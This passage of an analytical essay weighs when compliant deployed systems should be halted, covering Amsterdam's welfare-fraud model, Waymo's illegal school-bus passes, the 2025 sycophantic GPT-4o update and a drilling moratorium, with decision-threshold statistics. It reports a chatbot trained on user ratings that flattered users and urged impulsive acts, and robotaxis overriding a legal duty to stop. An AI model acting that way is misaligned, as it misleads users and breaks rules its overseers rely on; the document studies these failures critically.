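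If the groups' true rates differ, a model cannot treat them equally on every measure at once, but reducing the gap on one measure does not always widen it on another. Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off when it says it is "mathematically guaranteed" that reducing bias in the false positive rate will increase bias in the false discovery rate, in the share flagged, or in both. A perfect model would have smaller gaps than the original model on all three measures. It would flag 470 of the 1,000 Dutch applicants and 597 of the 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, which would shrink the gap in the share flagged from 18.5 percentage points to 12.7, and both error rates would be zero for both groups. Nobody can build a perfect model, but a more accurate one may narrow several gaps together. When Amsterdam adjusted its model, however, the gap in the false positive rate narrowed while the gap in the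 false discovery rate grew.

The values of *p* may also be unreliable, because they reflect investigators' decisions and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. If investigators judged foreign applicants more harshly, the true rates may be closer than 47% and 60%, and some flags counted as correct were mistakes.

### From a fair test to a biased pilot

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely than Dutch nationals to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The city also tested its caseworkers and found that they had more often wrongly flagged women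 and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to applications from non-Western nationals that had warranted investigation, and more weight to such applications from Western nationals. For applications that had not warranted investigation, they did the reverse. The retrained model had almost the same false positive share for both groups. The developers did not try to correct other biases. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and the gap widened. The city later said that its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

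By then Smart Check had passed the checks the city had set for it. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved it. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the government's public Algorithm Register records the city's view that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

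In mid-2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, the register from April to July.) Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The bias by nationality had reversed, so Dutch applicants fared worse than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations mostly rose, though the model was meant to reduce it. The model was also hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

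Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries, so the model was calibrated for far more errors than occurred in the pilot. The city could have fixed that by raising the cut-off. The new bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% gap would mean that it wrongly flagged 146 women and 120 men. Chance alone would produce a difference that large, in either direction, in about one pilot in twelve.

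The pilot also had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many women the caseworkers would have wrongly flagged that summer. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center says a person also reviewed each application. The accounts may differ because, according to the register, an enforcement officer checked the applications that Smart Check had already flagged, which is not an independent second screening.

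In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said that it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months of testing.

The halt was right under the standard of fair distribution, but the case for it is much weaker under the comparison standard, because the city went back to caseworkers who had shown a bias in the same direction, against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that returning to the old process was itself a decision in favour of a biased system. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials. The best answer in this case is that the model had no benefit to offset its bias, since it caused more investigations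 without making them noticeably more accurate. That justifies stopping the model, but the caseworkers' bias still needs to be addressed, and the city has repeatedly postponed its promised report on that bias.

Some critics would have stopped Smart Check whatever the pilot had found. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents benefit recipients, wrote in March 2022 that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It added that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. This second argument differs from the first because it depends on weighing harm against benefit, so a higher fraud rate or a gentler investigation could change its conclusion. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, doubted that a government should be allowed to use data on past behaviour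 to judge what its citizens will do, an objection that such changes would not address.

### A safer average and a repeated offence

Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its record is a hard test for the comparison standard because its cars crash far less often than human drivers do but repeatedly broke a law that protects children.

Through June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same places:

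| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 1,020 crashes with injuries, and Waymo had about 180. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator. Other researchers can download the data and repeat the work, and peer-reviewed journals have published Waymo's methods.

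Waymo adjusts the comparison for the parts of each city where its cars drive but not for the time of day. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so a careful, sober driver would come closer to Waymo's rate. The figure for human injuries also includes an estimate for crashes that nobody reported to the police. These limits seem unlikely to reverse a difference of 82%.

But none of these figures would change if a car drove past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. In the US, a school bus picking up or dropping off children flashes red lights and extends a stop sign from its side, and other drivers must wait. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation in October.

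*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, describes the cause. Waymo had programmed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting behind or opposite a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be in the bus's way, and drove on. Both rules were sensible, but the cars wrongly put the rule against obstructing a bus ahead of the rule to wait for it.

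Waymo installed corrected software between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its Safety Board reviewed the matter, including figures on how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. The recall changed nothing in the cars, which already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo vehicles and asked the company to stop driving at the times when children travel to and from school. In an email of 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA asked whether Waymo would do so. Waymo refused to suspend service because it believed that the correction was enough, according to *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025).

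By January the district had counted 23 offences, and its spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that they had continued after the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of them. On 12 January a Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus and sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

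In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified occurred after Waymo reported the correction complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The inquiry does not establish that the correction failed. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that later that month Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice more, because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had not stayed stopped when police signalled by hand.

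Does the safer average excuse the offences? One answer is that it does, at least as long as the offences injure nobody. In October 2025 the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, by NHTSA's estimate. If Waymo had parked every car and people had driven those miles instead, the published rates imply about six more crashes with injuries each week:

(3.77 − 0.67) × 2 = 6.2

Human drivers pass school buses too, and five of them probably did on 12 January, so parking the fleet might not have made the buses safer. On this view, anyone who would stop the cars has to explain to the people hurt in those six crashes why a traffic offence that hurt no one mattered more.

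The opposite answer is that the safe average cannot justify the violation, because the cars did not need to break the law to achieve it. They avoid crashes because they see well and react quickly, and they could do both while stopped for a school bus. Police do not cancel a careful driver's ticket because of 20 years without an accident, and Austin issued Waymo tickets of $300. A child crossing in front of a bus relies on every driver stopping. The absence of injuries so far is also weak evidence about the risk, because a rare collision with a child might not show up in a few dozen incidents.

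The two answers mostly apply to different decisions. Waymo's average is a strong argument against withdrawing the whole fleet, but Austin's schools asked only to keep the cars off the road at certain hours. The overall crash rate is nearly irrelevant to that decision, which depends on how often Waymo's cars pass a stopped school bus, per bus they meet, compared with the human drivers who would replace them. Waymo's board had some figures for human drivers in December 2025, but the recall report does not include them. Without them, the district's request was reasonable, since it would have suspended service for a few hours on school days while the company showed that its correction worked. The case for the request grew stronger in January, when the cars continued to pass stopped buses.

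Waymo does not treat the average as decisive. It writes that it determines what level of safety is reasonable through a separate review before each release, and that its crash comparison is not meant to establish this.

### Who judges

In both cases the operator made the first judgement. An operator has the data and can act fastest, but it can also pick the standard that suits it. Waymo's board considered how human drivers behave and then recalled the software, while the company kept its cars running during school hours. Amsterdam did better in one respect, because it chose its measure of fairness before it saw the results, and the team knew that the project would end if they could not correct the bias.

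The people affected often apply a different standard. Amsterdam's Participation Council persuaded the city to drop some features, including age, but it could not stop the pilot. De Koning thought its members would never have approved Smart Check because they feared another scandal. That may be true, but they were also the people whose homes the investigators would visit. Giving affected people the final word would be harder to defend with robotaxis. Parents in Austin know that a car passed their child's bus, but the people who escaped injury in the 841 crashes Waymo estimates it avoided don't know who they are, so they can't speak up.

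A regulator can represent both groups and obtain figures that the public never sees. NHTSA treated the illegal passes by Waymo's cars as a safety defect even though the cars crashed less than human drivers do. But it was slow, and opened its inquiry into the correction almost a year after Waymo had installed it. Regulators also differ in what they can order an operator to do.

An individual's rights count for most in court. In 1984 a Dutch welfare office cut the benefits of Albine Grumböck, a single mother, after a neighbour who worked there secretly watched her home and noted a male friend's visits. She sued and won. Her complaint would have stood however much fraud such surveillance uncovered. In France, campaigners are now suing the national welfare authority over an algorithm that they say discriminates against disabled people and those on low incomes. But a court usually acts only after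 the harm, and only if somebody knows about it and can afford to sue.

One body can choose the standard and another can apply it every day. An elected council could set a limit on unequal treatment and leave officials to monitor the system and stop it when it exceeds that limit. Amsterdam's council never had the chance to set such a limit for Smart Check. Its members heard about the system in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start, and Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the city was informing them rather than asking them to vote.

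## The case for halting a compliant system, and the objections

Suppose that an operator, a regulator or a court has decided that a compliant system is causing unacceptable harm. It doesn't yet follow that anyone should stop it. The harm may be rarer than it looks, the people who rely on the system may lose more than its victims gain, or a small repair may be enough. An argument for stopping the system has to deal with all of these possibilities, and it needs four premises:

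1. Meeting a specification is evidence that a system is acceptable, but does not make it so.
2. Evidence from use can outweigh that evidence.
3. Once it does, leaving the system running costs more in expectation than stopping it.
4. No smaller measure would remove the harm in time.

If all four premises hold, the operator should halt the system, or at least the part that causes the harm. Anyone who accepts them and still wants to keep it running needs a separate reason, such as a legal duty to provide the service. The first two premises are general, and anyone who rejects either must oppose every halt of this kind. The other two depend on the facts, so someone can accept the argument and still oppose a particular halt.

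### What a passed test is worth

A supplier might reject the first premise on the ground that the parties settled what is acceptable in the specification. That is fair as far as payment goes, since a company that delivers what the contract asked for has usually earned its fee, even if the buyer asked for the wrong thing. But the welfare applicants whose payments stop never signed the contract, and they still have to pay rent. European legislators evidently did not think compliance settled the matter, since Article 82 of the AI Act would then have no purpose.

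How much evidence a passed test provides depends on how often an unacceptable system would also pass. In terms of odds,

odds that the system is acceptable after the test = odds before × P(pass | acceptable) ÷ P(pass | unacceptable),

where P(pass | acceptable) is the probability that an acceptable system passes. Suppose a developer starts with odds of 9 to 1 that an update is acceptable. If 95% of acceptable updates pass a test and only 20% of unacceptable ones do, a pass raises the odds to about 43 to 1. If both kinds pass equally often, the odds stay at 9 to 1, and a hundred more tests of that sort would not change them.

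Passing a test can even be evidence against a system. Suppose the fault is flattery and the test measures whether users like the answers. If 90% of flattering updates pass but only 60% of the others do, a pass lowers the odds that an update is free of flattery from 9:1 to 6:1. Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI in the spring of 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained updates to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. In the last stage, the model writes answers, a set of "reward signals" scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory and used more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In the company's early assessment, together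 they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on sets of test questions ("offline evaluations") and checked its safety, mainly against malicious users. It also ran A/B tests, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. None of the launch checks measured sycophancy. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, and some reported that its behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI chose to rely on the measurements over these impressions and launched the update.

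Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. According to four of them, users in the A/B tests preferred the version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate the user and to prolong the conversation. Three employees recalled that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests.

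| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored early use and users' reactions; late on Sunday, changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
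| Friday 2 May | Published its explanation |

OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Complaints began at once. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot said it had potential.

The second premise holds in this case, even though the complaints were far less systematic than the tests. The offline evaluations contained no measure of flattery and the A/B tests rewarded it, so they gave OpenAI little or no reason to think the update was free of it. Users' examples were directly relevant to the fault. If evidence is 100 times more likely to come from an unacceptable system than from an acceptable one, the odds formula turns odds of 6 to 1 that the system is acceptable into odds of about 17 to 1 that it is not.

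OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was impressions or rough proxies and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Nearly all of these changes concern the decision to launch, and none sets a condition for withdrawing a model already in use.

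### Two meanings of "the specification"

OpenAI also had written guidelines for how its models should behave. The version in force at the launch, the *Model Spec* (2025), has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". According to that section, the assistant should act as "a firm sounding board" when users ask for criticism and should not change its position on a factual question just to agree with them.

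The April update met the criteria on which OpenAI approved the launch, which makes it a compliant system in the sense used here, but it violated the company's published description of good behaviour. A sceptic could object that this disqualifies the example, because OpenAI had only to enforce a rule it already had. The objection has some merit, because the rule meant that once complaints arrived, nobody at the company had to argue from first principles that flattery was a fault. But at the launch no test measured whether the model obeyed the rule, so the staff who felt uneasy could not point to a failed requirement. OpenAI concedes that stating its goals is not enough without strong evaluations to back them.

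An operator that says "the system meets its specification" should say which document it means. A hospital might have a list of accuracy targets and a separate policy that staff must have time to act on every alert. A warning system could meet the targets while making the policy impossible to follow.

### Noisy warnings

Impressions and complaints are unreliable, and a developer that acted on all of them would halt many good systems. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, remarks in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints about a model getting worse often turn out to be unfounded, though they were true in the case he was discussing. But Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests over its testers' judgment.

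Suppose a developer prepares 100 updates, of which five are harmful. Its testers feel uneasy about four of the harmful ones and 19 of the 95 harmless ones. If the developer withdrew every update that made them uneasy, 19 of its 23 withdrawals would be mistakes. We can't tell from the GPT-4o case whether real testers do better than this, because OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers disliked an update that proved harmless.

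But automated measurements are noisy too. In August 2025 users of Claude, the AI model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, began to report worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* admits that the company could not at first distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback, that its evaluations did not capture the decline, and that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". It opened an investigation in late August and found three bugs. The first dated from 5 August and initially affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, but in the worst hour of 31 August it affected 16%. The case shows that complaints can be right while the tests look normal, although these were malfunctions and so not evidence of a compliant system doing harm.

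A developer can also investigate a warning before deciding whether to halt the system. In the invented example, suppose staff spend two days reading conversations from each of the 23 suspect updates, confirm all four harmful ones and clear 18 of the 19 others. The developer then withdraws five updates, one of them wrongly. Some complaints are easy to check. Anyone can read the answer about the cereal café in a few seconds and ask the model the same question a hundred times, whereas "It feels less intelligent" is too vague to check this way. Repeating the question helps show whether a bad answer is common or rare, which matters because users share the most absurd answers they get, and 500 million users will encounter almost every kind of absurd answer at least once.

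The objection is also weaker before a launch. If OpenAI had listened to its testers and they had been wrong, the harm would have been a delay to an update it expected to be fairly subtle.

An operator that relies on complaints will also miss some harm, however carefully it reads them. People who enjoy flattery have no reason to complain about it, and someone convinced by a chatbot that they have made a great discovery may be delighted. In March 2025, before the HH update, OpenAI's leaders received many puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

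### Stable rules and the drilling moratorium

Developers object to the second premise for a different reason. They invest on the understanding that a system that meets the rules may run. If an official can still halt it because they judge it harmful, the rules offer little protection, and the official may act out of panic or for political reasons. A US court took this worry seriously in *Hornbeck v. Salazar*, a case about oil rigs.

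On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started an enormous oil spill. On 28 May Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended drilling of all new deepwater wells for six months. The order stopped work on 33 wells that already had permits. Most of the rigs had passed a government inspection since the explosion. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied ships to the industry, sued along with about 40 other companies.

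On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium. US law lets a court set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious", for example because the agency failed to explain how the facts support it. *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (Feldman, 2010) found that the companies would probably win on this ground. The department's report dealt with one accident and did not analyze the danger from the other 33 rigs. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" Feldman asked. The report discussed risks at depths beyond 1,000 feet, but the moratorium began at 500. Nothing suggested that Salazar had considered a narrower measure, such as suspending individual rigs until they met new safety rules. The report also gave the impression that outside experts had approved the moratorium, when several of them publicly opposed it.

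Feldman accepted that the rigs' compliance "may be irrelevant if the regulations are insufficient", which is close to the first premise. He objected instead that the department had not connected its evidence to the rigs it stopped.

On the day the industry won, Salazar announced that he would issue a new order. Southwick (2013) recounts in the later appeal ruling, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*, that a senior official told companies six days later to expect a second moratorium, and that one person present understood this as a signal not to spend money on restarting. On 12 July the department replaced the first order with another of the same scope, with fuller reasons and more evidence. The Fifth Circuit then dismissed the case about the first order as moot in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010), so no higher court ruled on whether that order had been arbitrary.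 Salazar lifted the second moratorium on 12 October, a few weeks early.

Feldman held the department in contempt of court and awarded the companies about $530,000 in costs, but the appeal court reversed the decision two to one in 2013. Southwick explains that the injunction rested only on a "procedural failure to explain" and did not forbid the department from trying again with a better explanation.

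Feldman demanded evidence about each rig, but the environmental law group Earthjustice thought the comparison with aircraft supported the moratorium. In Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, its attorney David Guest argued that after a 747 crashed, a government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew the cause. Regulators did much the same with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, but those aircraft shared a design, whereas the 33 wells belonged to different operators.

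The evidence of a shared fault was stronger than Feldman allowed. In one study, the devices meant to cut through the pipe in an emergency failed on three of the six rigs tested. In January 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that the failures "place in doubt the safety culture of the entire industry". It called the root causes "systemic" and warned that without reform they "might well recur", as MPR News' *Panel* (2011) reports. Feldman could not have known of these findings in June 2010, but the department could have relied more on the evidence it had.

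With AI, whether individual evidence is needed depends on where the harm comes from. Every user of the HH update had the same model, so a training fault that appeared in one conversation was evidence about all users. The Epic sepsis model's results varied between hospitals, so each hospital would need its own evidence.

The case bears mainly on halts that a government imposes. OpenAI could withdraw its own update without proving anything to a judge, but a regulator that stops another company's system has to expect a challenge. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a recent example. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated bypass of the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national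 security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Full access returned on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter against the bypass.

In that episode the developers' objection is convincing, because a company that isn't told the standard or the evidence can't know how to comply next time. But the objection applies only to unexplained halts, and a duty to give reasons would meet it. Anthropic itself accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe systems, provided it used a fair and open process based on technical facts. Salazar needed 20 days after the ruling to produce a fuller explanation, however, so in an emergency a regulator may have to stop a system on brief reasons and complete them while the halt is in force.

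### People who lose from a halt

The third premise compares the expected harm from leaving a system running with the expected loss from stopping it. The expected harm is the probability that the system does harm multiplied by the size of that harm, over the time a fix would take. The expected loss is whatever people lose by using the fallback instead. The larger the harm is relative to this loss, the less likely it has to be for stopping to be the better choice.

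The drilling moratorium shows how much harm a halt can do. It covered rigs that had no part in the spill, and the National Commission heard from rig workers who faced foreclosure because of it. Perez notes that rigs left the Gulf and that two drilling companies later went bankrupt, and cites an estimate of roughly 60,000 lost jobs. Some of these losses outlasted the halt. The blowout itself killed 11 people and caused economic losses that the commission put at tens of billions of dollars. The department also feared that it could not cope with another blowout while the first was absorbing its resources. This was a sound reason to expect a second accident to do more harm than usual, whatever the quality of the other rigs. Nobody knows whether the moratorium prevented a second blowout, so even in hindsight it is hard to say whether it prevented more harm than it caused.

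The rollback of the HH update is easier to judge. The fallback was a version of the same chatbot from late March, so users kept the service and lost only about a month of improvements. Many of them had preferred the new version in the A/B tests, so a defender of the update could say that OpenAI took away something people liked. But someone who asks whether a business plan is sound wants to avoid losing money, and praising a bad plan doesn't help them do that.

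The same reasoning may have led OpenAI to stop its rollback too early. The late-March version, known internally as GG, was also sycophantic, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had that fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had improved performance in mathematics, science and coding. So the company weighed a benefit to many users against a harm to a few, and kept GG.

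It did so without knowing how many people were at risk. The two reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases don't establish that ChatGPT caused the crises, or which version was responsible. In August OpenAI made a less validating model, GPT-5, the default, and some users felt they had lost a friend. The company then analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. Many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT. Still, a similar count in April would have shown whether the group at risk was small enough for better answers in mathematics to outweigh the harm.

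The people who lose from a halt are often not the people it protects, as the rig workers' case shows. This is a reason to keep a halt narrow and short, or to compensate those who lose from it. It would justify leaving the system running only if their losses were larger than the harm the halt prevents.

### Repairing the system or the specification instead

An operator who can remove the harm without a halt should do so, and the fourth premise allows for this. The choice depends on whether the repair works and how soon. OpenAI rewrote the system prompt on the Sunday night, which it could do faster than replace the model. By its own account, this reduced much of the harm, but not all of it. The repair was useful because it limited the harm during the day or so that the rollback took.

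Anthropic relied on repairs alone in the spring of 2026, after users complained about Claude Code, its programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reasoned less by default, to answer faster | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
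| An instruction told the model to write less | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Two of the three were deliberate changes that had performed acceptably in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic initially left the first in place and added notices and a menu so that users could turn the reasoning back up. Most users stayed with the default, and the company eventually restored the old setting.

Switching off Claude Code would have been a wrongful halt, because the harm was poorer code, users could change the reasoning setting themselves, and programmers would have lost a tool that still mostly worked. But 34 days is a long time to wait for a repair if the harm is serious. If the invented welfare office expected a repair to take that long, it should stop acting on the flags while the engineers work.

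The other proposal is to amend the specification. OpenAI clearly needed to do this. It was already working on tests for sycophancy in April 2025, and Anthropic had developed one in 2022. But a new test doesn't protect people using the current version. If OpenAI had added a requirement that the HH update failed, it would still have had to decide whether to leave HH running until a better version was ready. An operator under pressure can also weaken the specification by raising the permitted rate of harm until the system passes again.

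Amendment works better when combined with a halt. Feldman had suggested stopping individual rigs until they met the new safety rules. The Department of the Interior's October announcement, *Salazar* (2010), came close to this. An operator could resume drilling once its chief executive certified compliance with all the rules, old and new, and it could show that it had equipment available to contain a blowout.

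## How much evidence should trigger a halt

Operators rarely know for certain that a system is doing unacceptable harm. They have a few bad cases, or a rise in errors that could be chance, and must decide whether that is enough to justify a halt. The decision depends on how bad it would be to halt an acceptable system compared with leaving a harmful one running.

### A threshold from two costs

Let *p* be the probability that the system is harmful, F the cost of a wrongful halt and M the cost of a missed halt. An operator that halts the system loses F if the system was acceptable, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × F. An operator that leaves the system running loses M if the system is harmful, so its expected loss is *p* × M. Halting is the better choice when

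*p* × M > (1 − *p*) × F,

which rearranges to

*p* > F ÷ (F + M).

The threshold depends only on how bad a missed halt is relative to a wrongful one, so we don't need an absolute value for either. If a missed halt is nine times as bad, we can set F = 1 and M = 9, which gives a threshold of 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%.

To use the rule, an operator needs an estimate of *p*. Suppose that about one in 20 comparable systems has turned out to be harmful, which gives a prior probability (the probability before any evidence from use) of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that serious events occur on average once per 10,000 uses if the system is acceptable and five times if it is harmful. If the events are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of *k* events is *m*ᵏe⁻ᵐ ÷ *k*! when the average is *m*. Dividing the chance under "harmful" (*m* = 5) by the chance under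 "acceptable" (*m* = 1) gives the likelihood ratio:

5ᵏ × e⁻⁴, or about 5ᵏ × 0.018.

Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds that the system is harmful.

| Serious events in 10,000 uses | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the system is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.46 | 2% |
| 3 | 2.3 | 11% |
| 4 | 11 | 38% |
| 5 | 57 | 75% |

The third event triggers a halt because it raises the probability that the system is harmful above 10%. Two events are twice the average for an acceptable system, but they lower that probability from 5% to 2% because a harmful system would usually have produced more by then.

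Halting at 11% means that the operator will usually be wrong. Among 1,000 systems like this one, 950 would be acceptable and 50 harmful. The table shows what would happen if the operator of each looked once, after 10,000 uses:

| Halt if there are at least | Wrongful halts | Missed halts | Total cost (F = 1, M = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 events | 251 | 2.02 | 269 |
| 3 events | 76 | 6.23 | 132 |
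| 4 events | 18 | 13.25 | 137 |

Halting after three events gives the lowest total loss, even though 76 of about 120 halts are wrongful. An operator that judged itself by the share of its halts that were justified would wait for a fourth event and fail to halt twice as many harmful systems. The difference in total loss between the two policies is small, though, so it isn't worth arguing about whether M is 9 or 8.

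Larger changes do matter. This table gives the number of events in 10,000 uses that triggers a halt:

| Cost of a missed halt | Threshold | Prior 1% | Prior 5% | Prior 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = F | 50% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| M = 9F | 10% | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| M = 99F | 1% | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Each event multiplies the odds by five, so a fivefold change in the cost ratio or the prior odds changes the number of events needed to trigger a halt by about one. An operator can therefore use rough estimates of both, as long as they are the right order of magnitude.

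The more likely error is leaving out somebody's losses. An operator that halts a system bears much of F itself, in lost revenue or extra work, while M falls mostly on other people. If the invented welfare office counted only its own losses and left out the rent that applicants can't pay, it might set M equal to F and wait for the fifth event.

### Why daily checks raise false alarms

The calculation above assumes that operators check the data only once. Most check it every day, which invalidates the statistical test they are most likely to use.

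An ordinary significance test calculates a p-value, the probability that an acceptable system would produce results at least this bad by chance. By convention, a p-value below 5% counts as an alarm. One planned check of an acceptable system therefore has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the operator runs a separate test on each day's data for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%.

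False alarms accumulate more slowly when an operator tests all the data collected so far, instead of each day's separately, because the results overlap from day to day. Five evenly spaced checks still raise the chance of a false alarm to about 14%, and an operator that kept checking forever would be certain to get one. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrated this with 1,000 simulated streams of up to 1,000 observations each. They set the error level at 10%, and a standard method stayed near that level when applied once but soon exceeded it when they recalculated the result as data arrived.

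Splitting the permitted error among the checks is a valid correction, but Podkopaev and Ramdas found that it produced looser estimates than methods built for continuous use. An operator using it would therefore need more data to notice the same harm.

Frequent checks also complicate the cost rule, although its probabilities remain correct if its assumptions hold. One serious event in the first 500 uses gives an 18% probability of harm, well above the threshold. An acceptable system has about a 19% chance of producing an event early enough to cross the threshold, so an operator that checked constantly would wrongly halt at least that share of acceptable systems, compared with 8% for the single check. The formula is for an operator that has only one chance to halt the system. An operator that will check again tomorrow risks only one more day's harm by waiting, and should wait for more evidence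 if that harm is small compared with F.

### Tests that allow for repeated looks

The statistician Abraham Wald published a test in 1945 that builds waiting into the procedure. After each observation, the tester updates the likelihood ratio and compares it with two boundaries. Above the upper one the tester concludes that the system is harmful, below the lower one that it is acceptable, and in between the tester keeps collecting data. If α is the tolerated chance of a wrongful halt and β the tolerated chance of a missed one, the boundaries are approximately

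upper = (1 − β) ÷ α and lower = β ÷ (1 − α).

For α = 5% and β = 10%, the upper boundary is 18 and the lower is 0.105. In the example, each serious event multiplies the ratio by five, and every 1,000 uses reduce it by about a third. Three events within the first 4,800 uses would cross the upper boundary, and 5,600 uses without any event would cross the lower one.

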